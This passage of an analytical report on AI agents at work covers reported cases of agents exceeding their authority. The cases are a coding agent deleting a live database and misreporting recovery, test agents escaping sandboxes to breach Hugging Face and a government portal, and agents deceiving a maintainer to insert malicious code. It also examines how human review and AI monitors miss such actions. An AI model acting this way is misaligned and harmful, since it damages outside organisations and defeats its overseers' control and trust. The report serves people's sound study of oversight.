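People who expect large gains reply that firms have only begun to reorganise. They expect a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve. When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms first spend time and money on training, new procedures and redesigned jobs. Official statistics count most of that spending as a cost but leave out the value of what it builds, so measured productivity stalls or falls. It rises later, when firms benefit from the new arrangements without paying for them again.

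Suppose the wholesaler's staff spend 5% of their hours for two years agreeing a standard invoice format with suppliers and rebuilding the payment process. During those years the firm handles 5% fewer orders with the same staff, so it looks less productive. If the new process then saves 8% of their hours, output per hour rises above its old level, a gain that a survey in the second year would have missed.

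Some of the evidence fits this account. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers, the 6% of respondents with the largest gains, had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But there were only 92 high performers, and well-run organisations may be better at both redesigning work and making money. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* also expect larger gains later, although they reported a slight rise in productivity so far. A strict J-curve would start with a fall.

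The argument's weakness is that people can use it to excuse any disappointing result. Someone who says in 2026 that the gains are coming can say the same in 2030. It is useful only if its supporters say which firms should gain first, and by when.

The best test would be to follow the same firms over several years. If the gains are just late, firms that redesigned their work in 2025 should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same agents and changed nothing else. If they haven't pulled ahead after several years, the effect is probably small. Researchers may soon be able to make part of this comparison, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year and the Census Bureau has begun asking about training, changes to workflow and new investment. By early 2029, researchers can also check whether the executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain came true.

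Researchers can test sooner in software whether firms are adapting. If they are, releases should start to catch up with the growth in code as teams find better ways to review it, and people should use more of the released software. If releases stay far behind, the human bottleneck is lasting. Researchers would also need to measure faults, because a team can release more by checking less.

To measure agents' work, surveys would have to cover how many tasks agents complete, how many of their actions take effect without approval, and how many hours people spend checking and correcting them. The questions would also have to stay the same from one survey to the next. The Census Bureau changed its main AI question in November 2025 and again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The second change seems to have made little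 difference, as the share of firms answering yes went from 24.6% to 24.2%. Neither version covers agents separately.

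## Whether agents exceed their authority, and what harm results

Agents sometimes exceed their delegated authority, but nobody knows how often. The surveys of AI use don't cover it, so the evidence comes from individual cases and tests.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something its deployer has not permitted, even if its login allows it. If a wholesaler's invoice agent misreads a delivery record and pays £900 for parts that never came, it has made an ordinary mistake, because it applied the firm's rule but got a fact wrong. If it changed the supplier's bank details without permission, it would exceed its authority, even if nobody lost money. Ordinary mistakes may cost firms more in total, but a firm can estimate that cost by checking a sample of past payments. Unpermitted actions are harder to look for, because someone must first think of what the agent might do.

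### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was writing software with Replit's coding agent. He had announced a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live production database. Lemkin reported the deletion himself, sharing screenshots in which the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

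The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive offered him a refund and said the deletion "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

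The lasting harm was small, and The Stack dismissed the affair as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered his data. Anyone who used the entry to count destroyed databases would wrongly include this one. Still, he got the data back because Replit kept backups, and the agent would presumably have deleted the database even if there had been none.

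### The Hugging Face breach

In the next case, OpenAI, a developer, lost track of its agents. In July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used a set of puzzles called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to reach a hidden answer. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. It could install extra software through an internal OpenAI service.

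Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found a way to exchange messages. In five days those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

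Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden answers by cheating. But they had read about ExploitGym online and wrongly concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

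OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the company assumed the activity was part of the test and let it continue, according to a lawsuit California's attorney general filed in November (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal software service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and testing resumed. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

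Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity three days later, and OpenAI staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. According to the lawsuit, Hugging Face's security team had to spend two weeks repairing the damage. OpenAI responded by locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying training and tightening the isolation of its sandboxes. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

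OpenAI argues that its customers are better protected than its test environment was. When it repeated the puzzles with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the breach, with monitors it had improved using what it learned from it.

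Wijk and colleagues did not check those claims. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and focused mostly on the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what happened before and after that week comes largely from OpenAI. They had to let the company remove non-public information, though they say they noted anything important that it removed. Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI did not give them access to the internal model behind the attack.

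On 20 September, an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the new monitoring caught this within about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found similar earlier cases that its monitoring had ranked as less severe than it should have.

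### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine, a task that an office might set. OpenAI had assigned the task during an internal evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it got into the portal's server, read public and non-public files, and left a small test file behind.

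The government did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing old runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

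OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability and worked to secure the site, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion.

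The Medicare case is more worrying for ordinary firms than the attack on Hugging Face, even though it did less damage. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to break into software, and they broke into the wrong software, whereas nobody had asked the Medicare agent to break into anything. A junior researcher who found that some figures were not public would ask for them or report that she couldn't get them. The wholesaler might give an agent a similar task, such as finding out whether a new supplier pays its debts, and some of the best information would be on pages closed to the public.

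OpenAI has found many smaller cases. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Mediafax lists agents that used exposed passwords, reached parts of websites meant for internal use, or got around subscription barriers. OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The Hugging Face breach remains the most severe incident OpenAI has identified, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

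### Tests of agents' behaviour

One advantage of tests over news reports is that the tester knows how many runs there were. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

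| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the conduct began, when its security staff saw data leaving through a network that hides the sender. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. It is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

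What authority these agents had is debatable. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed the people they were deceiving were part of the test.

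Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, because the sample is small. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single line of activity. The test shows that current models can act without permission, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often they would do so elsewhere.

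Other tests, such as Anthropic's early 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. According to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT context handling for sensitive conversations*, Anthropic has since described a training stage that teaches models how it wants them to behave, and reports large drops in misconduct in such scenarios. This is encouraging, but a company's own scenarios may resemble what it trained the model on. Short scenarios also may not reproduce the conditions of the 2026 incidents, which involved real websites and long, difficult tasks.

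### Four causes

The cases have four main causes, and most have more than one.

| Case | Excess permission | Wrong goal | Outside attack | Missing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | The agent could delete live data | It made changes during a freeze | None known | An instruction was the only thing requiring approval |
| Hugging Face | A shared service gave agents a route out | Agents tried to satisfy a check that did not exist | None known | Staff saw warnings but resumed testing |
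| Medicare portal | The agent had web access without the usual safeguards | It treated a refusal as an obstacle | None known | OpenAI found the breach 54 days later |
| AISI's tests | Agents had open internet access | Some wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed | None known | Nobody watched the runs live |

Excess permission is the easiest cause to correct, and Replit corrected it within days by separating the databases. It does not fully explain what happened at OpenAI, which had tried to keep its agents offline. The later discussion of limits covers how to design permissions that agents cannot bypass.

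The next cause is commonly called "misread goal", though some of these agents showed signs of understanding their limits. In the transcripts that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal. Another hesitated until a third posted "GO" on the message board, then treated the post as authorisation. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. If the agents' written reasoning is even roughly accurate, clearer instructions would not have prevented the attack.

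There is less evidence on outside attacks. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw in a ChatGPT research agent that left users' email vulnerable, and OpenAI fixed it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*. The FSB's life insurer also found in tests that people could manipulate its agents. Neither case is a confirmed theft, but that is little reassurance, because a victim may not know that planted text caused a loss, or may prefer not to publicise it. AISI's agents also planted instructions for other people's coding assistants to read, so an agent that exceeds its authority in one organisation can attack another.

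A lack of supervision rarely starts an incident, but it affects how long one lasts. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, then one hour to stop it. OpenAI noticed the September case in 15 minutes but took hours to end it. The Medicare agent had finished its run long before anyone looked. The wholesaler's manager reviews only payments, so she would not notice an email the agent should not have sent.

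Outsiders often have to rely on a developer's account of what caused an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Until an incident has been investigated this way, a firm that lists it under "excess permission" may have recorded only the most obvious cause.

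### The missing base rate

To say how risky agents are, one would need a rate:

rate = unauthorised actions ÷ all actions that agents take

Outside a few tests, nobody has a figure for the denominator of that fraction. There is no reliable figure for the numerator either, partly because people count different things, so their numbers can't be added together. The Hugging Face breach can be counted as one incident, 700 agents or the 17,600 actions that California alleges. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it has notified, while the lawsuit's figure of at least 80 is the number of times the company allegedly lost control. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

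An automatically generated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) states that about 25 of 44 incidents involved deception. METR analysed only cases in which something had already gone wrong, so this proportion does not measure how often agents deceive people in general.

The public also hears about only some incidents. A simple formula describes the loss:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

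If firms notice half of their incidents and disclose a tenth of those, 20 reports would imply 400 incidents. The true shares are unknown, but they may be low even at companies under close scrutiny. California alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the 80 losses of control. No court has yet tested this claim, though Infobae's headline treats it as an admission. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in mid-September the company was still introducing a process for staff to raise safety problems internally.

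According to the Russian edition of Inc., OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces these risks but the lawsuit singles it out. If that is right, OpenAI may appear so often in this evidence partly because it searched its records and published what it found, whereas a company that never looked would have a cleaner record. News coverage, on the other hand, makes harm look more common than it is, because reporters cover a deleted database even when the owner restores it, but not an agent that pays 2,000 bills correctly.

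A manager could reasonably treat unauthorised actions by an agent as a remote risk even if they were common enough across the economy for a regulator to treat them as routine. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If, for illustration, there were 10,000 unauthorised episodes in 2 billion runs, the rate would be one in 200,000. At the same rate per invoice, the wholesaler would expect one episode in about eight years, and 10,000 similar firms would expect about 100 a month between them.

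Rates of misconduct in laboratory tests can't be applied to offices with much confidence. The tests made misconduct more likely because OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards, the tasks rewarded breaking into software, and some tasks were impossible. Frontier developers also run unreleased models in enormous numbers, which few other organisations do. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

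Other differences make an office riskier. A test agent had to find a password, but the invoice agent already has a login that can change bank details and make payments. Impossible tasks also arise at work, for example when a manager tells an agent to clear every overdue invoice but one supplier has sent no bank details. Even the specialist security staff at OpenAI and AISI took days or weeks to notice what their agents had done. An ordinary firm may have fewer incidents but discover a smaller share of them.

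A firm can at least estimate how often its own agent exceeds its authority. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. If the wholesaler checked six months of logs covering 12,000 payments and found none unauthorised, the rate could still be as high as one in 4,000, or one unauthorised payment every two months, each for up to £50,000. The estimate assumes that the checks would have caught such a payment, and a new model or tool would make it out of date.

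## Whether people can supervise agents

A firm can learn how often its agent exceeds its authority by checking the agent's past payments, but only if the people checking can recognise an unauthorised payment. Every arrangement that relies on people to catch an agent's mistakes has this weakness. The arrangements differ in when people check the work, how much of it they check, and whether another AI system checks it first.

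### Four forms of supervision

Human approval suits irreversible actions, because the action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds. But it takes a person's time for every action and delays good payments as well as bad ones.

Under human monitoring, an action goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so monitoring works only if there is time to step in. The wholesaler, for example, has until four o'clock. The person monitoring sees many actions together and may notice a pattern, such as five invoices from one supplier in a week, that she would miss if she approved them one at a time. But if she leaves early on a Friday, that afternoon's payments go out without anyone checking them.

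Sampling after the fact means checking a random selection of finished work. It usually comes too late to prevent a particular loss, but the firm can use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong and to find recurring faults.

A firm can also have a second AI system check each action and, if necessary, stop it or refer it to a person. Such a monitor can check everything at little cost and doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

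The costs are easier to compare at a larger firm. Suppose a national distributor's agent makes 2,000 payments a day, as many as the wholesaler's agent makes in a month, and gets 0.5% of them wrong, or ten a day. A reviewer takes two minutes to check a payment and catches 60% of the errors. An AI monitor refers eight of the ten wrong payments to a person, along with eight correct ones. All the figures in the table are invented, including these.

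| Form | What people do each day | Staff time | Wrong payments caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Check all 2,000 payments before the agent makes them | 67 hours | 6 |
| Human monitoring | Scan the list for an hour, then check 100 odd-looking payments, which include half of the wrong ones | 4.3 hours | 3, if the bank is still holding them |
| Sampling | Check 200 completed payments at random | 6.7 hours | 0.6 on average, after the money has left |
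| AI monitor | Spend ten minutes on each of the 16 payments it refers | 2.7 hours | Up to 8 |

Sampling looks poor here because the table treats errors as unrelated. Suppose instead that an update makes the agent misread invoices from one accounting package, so that 20 payments a day go wrong in the same way. Each has a 10% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 60% chance of looking wrong to the reviewer, which gives a 6% chance of being caught. The reviewers would have about a 71% chance of finding the fault on the first day and a 98% chance by the third. But if a fraudster gets a single payment of £40,000, the reviewers have only a 6% chance of catching it, and the money will already have gone.

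### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the review

If the distributor's two-minute check costs £1.50, including overheads, it is worth the money only if 0.5% × 60% × the loss is more than £1.50, which means a loss of more than £500. Over a day, nine people check all 2,000 payments for £3,000 and catch six errors, or £500 per error caught. If the reviewers are tired and catch only 20% of errors, the firm spends £3,000 to catch two, and the threshold rises to £1,500.

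Reviewers may catch fewer errors when they have more to review. If nine people check 2,000 payments, each gets more than 220, a full day of nearly identical invoices. They would probably be more alert if the firm sent them only the payments where a mistake would be expensive. Adding payments where a mistake would cost little can therefore make reviewers more likely to miss an expensive mistake. This effect is easy to overlook when applying the formula to one payment at a time.

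The loss also differs from the size of the invoice. If the distributor pays a regular supplier £5,000 twice, it will probably get the second payment back, but £900 paid to a fraudster is probably gone. Error rates vary too. If 5% of payments that follow a change of bank details are wrong, the threshold for those payments falls to £50, and the firm should check nearly all of them. This is the reasoning behind risk-based approval triggers like the FSB's. But a firm needs to know its error rates to use the formula, so it has to check a sample of payments that would otherwise not be worth checking.

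### Why people approve what they should refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites older warnings from automation research that people start to rely too much on a system when they cannot keep up with it.

In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked in a practice environment with a coding agent that regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the distributor's reviewers caught only 5% of errors, a two-minute check would be worthwhile only for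 losses above £6,000.

The test may make people look worse at supervising agents than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and clicking on a permission request takes much less thought than checking an invoice for two minutes. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command came at a random point, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

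The study also had no comparison group that received the same commands from a human colleague, so it can't separate excessive trust in a machine from ordinary boredom. This matters to a firm because asking less often would help with boredom but might do little about misplaced trust.

In real use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, which is better evidence of fatigue. A firm whose policy requires a person to approve every command might find that its programmers have turned the requests off.

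Experienced users seem to replace approval with monitoring. In its earlier study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent and step in when it matters.

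That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who interrupts for those reasons might still miss a harmful action. The same study found that people were at least somewhat involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so people supervise individual steps less when the work is harder to follow.

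Some supervision comes from the agent itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database, because Replit's agent went ahead without asking.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Code review, in which a colleague checks a programmer's change before approving it, is a good place to study supervision because it leaves a record. He et al. followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for AI to be used to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

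The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

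Although these percentages fell, the amount of human review rose, because the company now made about 310 changes for every 100 it had made before. The number on which a reviewer commented rose from 39 in those 100 to about 65 in the 310, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment throughout. Some of these approvals were probably careless, but a reviewer can also read a change closely and find nothing wrong. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were therefore silent approvals, which leave the least evidence of how carefully the reviewer considered the change.

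Automation bias doesn't explain this very well. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review than the others. Reviewers seem to have been short of time for everything, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer to complete after a person first looked at them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no increase in rounds.

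Reducing human review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. But these measures leave out undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. They studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them. Other firms may not double their output, and less of their review may be unnecessary.

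Public software projects show a similar but less consistent decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

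*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by a person and an AI system closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A firm that matched its checks to risk would review changes from people with little responsibility more closely.

### AI systems that monitor agents

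Some firms are closing the gap with AI monitors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Before the coding agent takes an action that could cause damage, a second model reviews it. This model is given the user's messages and the actions the agent has attempted. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

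The monitor first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. This step alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. The monitor then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. The full system still missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

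In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The distributor could have the same problem if a manager wrote "go ahead with the change" about a supplier's delivery address and the monitor treated this as permission to change the supplier's bank details. Anthropic says the system is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

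The distributor's table assumes roughly these error rates, but nobody has shown that they would apply to payments. A monitor given only the payment request couldn't detect that four valves were missing from the delivery. If the rates did hold, a monitor would make the reviewers' job much easier. Half of the payments they reviewed would be wrong, instead of one in 200, and they would have time to telephone the supplier. But they might stop worrying about the 1,984 payments that the monitor let through, two of which would be wrong.

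In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to its monitor, which blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught only six of the 116 it missed (5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that the monitor missed also tended to be harder for people to catch. Requiring both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, up from 89.0% with the monitor alone.

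In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes an attack in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to download some files before running its tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. Each step looks like normal work, and he doubts that any version of the monitor could stop it. He would rather keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

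Reid and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that a monitor may also share the agent's blind spots, even if it runs on another company's model. AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload of the people they assist, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Teams may instead be turning to AI because they are already overloaded.

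### One-off approvals in public bodies

Many public bodies supervise software at fixed points instead of continuously. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started or used a new kind of data. Supervision largely stopped once these units or individuals had given approval.

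Approving a system once and reviewing it again only when someone reports a change suits a database that works the same way every day. An agent that answers letters about housing benefit makes new decisions with every letter, but the unit that approved it has no reason to check those decisions if nobody reports a change. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents must supervise them from day to day, with some central coordination. They also want monitoring software that officials without technical training can use.

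Officials said that staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect tools as a further burden. Some project teams also cut back their plans before showing them to the compliance units, because they expected resistance. Interviewees reported better results when compliance experts joined the project team from the start.

Schmitz and colleagues recruited six officials through a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, and so small a group can't represent the public sector. The officials described how their agencies govern existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are an inference. But that inference doesn't depend on unusual features of German government, because any organisation that approves an agent once and never reviews it again will miss later changes.

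### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

Some economists expect the shortage of reviewers to spread across the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making work cheap to do while checking it still takes people with time and experience. The cost of verification, and no longer the cost of doing the work, would then limit how much useful output agents can add. In their model:

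cost to verify = wage × time until errors show ÷ reviewer's experience

Time matters because the reviewer remains responsible until an error appears. That may take milliseconds for a line of code that won't run, and years for a bad investment. Experience helps a reviewer foresee the result, but it is expensive. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times as much, checking costs 50% more.

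The most dangerous work is cheap to give to an agent but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will use agents for it anyway if other people bear part of the loss, and that firms will check only a sample of the work instead of all of it. They also expect reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if agents process all the invoices, the wholesaler may eventually have nobody who has handled enough real ones to recognise a forgery.

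This is a theoretical model, but some evidence fits it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released also fits the model. Catalini and colleagues cite the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as evidence for the predicted loss of expertise. That fall may mean fewer trained reviewers in ten years, but it doesn't show a shortage now.

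The model overstates the problem by counting agents' unverified work as worthless or harmful. A correct payment of £40 still reaches the supplier if nobody at the distributor checks it. In He and colleagues' study, about a third of changes had no human review by the end, and many of them were presumably useful.

Checking can also take much less effort than doing the work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this for mathematical proofs, which people can confirm without understanding how the AI system found them. Much of the distributor's checking is easy too, because a script can match invoices to orders and deliveries. The economists' claim is therefore strongest for work that requires judgement and whose errors are slow to appear.

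If they are right, the pay of experienced reviewers should rise relative to that of people who mainly produce work, and firms that cut back on review should find more serious faults years later. The software company's records end less than a year after its target was set, too early to test the second prediction.

### Reviewers who only take the blame

A common objection to human approval is that the person may be there mainly to take the blame. Someone who must approve 220 payments a day can't examine them all properly, but her name is on each one. If a payment is fraudulent, the firm can say that a trained employee approved it, and the manager who set her workload escapes attention. Catalini and colleagues call a reviewer "on the hook" for the outcome, which is fair only if she had a real chance to change it. Her presence may even increase the danger, because the firm may give the agent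 wider powers, believing that someone is checking.

The objection is convincing where people approve a constant stream of small requests. But a firm can ask for approval less often and at better-chosen points, and give the reviewer enough time and the power to refuse. There is some evidence that people behave differently under those conditions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work. Plans come up less often than permission requests and let the user see the whole task. Users may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, so the 39% doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous one, but they clearly aren't approving every plan by reflex.

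People can also resist pressure when they have real authority. The software maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's tests was free to say no, and no manager was waiting for the code.

The distributor could require approval for 60 payments a day, chosen because they are large, go to a new account or follow a change of bank details. At ten minutes each, these reviews would take ten hours and cost £450 instead of £3,000. If three of the 60 payments are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, each error caught costs about £190, and errors in these payments are the most likely to be expensive. The firm could leave the other 1,940 payments to an AI monitor and random sampling. He and colleagues similarly urge software companies to decide in advance what may go through without human review and to keep track of what people no longer look at.

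Ten minutes is long enough for a reviewer to telephone the supplier, using the number in the register rather than the one on the invoice. She also has to be able to delay a payment without being penalised. If her manager judges her by how many bills are paid on time, she has a reason to approve the doubtful ones. If she hasn't refused a payment all year, the firm can't tell whether the agent is very good or she has stopped checking, unless it plants errors in her queue, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

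## Limits built into the agent's working environment

A limit built into the agent's working environment applies to every payment, whereas a reviewer can stop a bad payment only if it reaches her queue and she recognises it as bad.

The wholesaler's agent has few such limits at present. To add them, the firm would start by finding out which agents it has.

### An inventory and an identity

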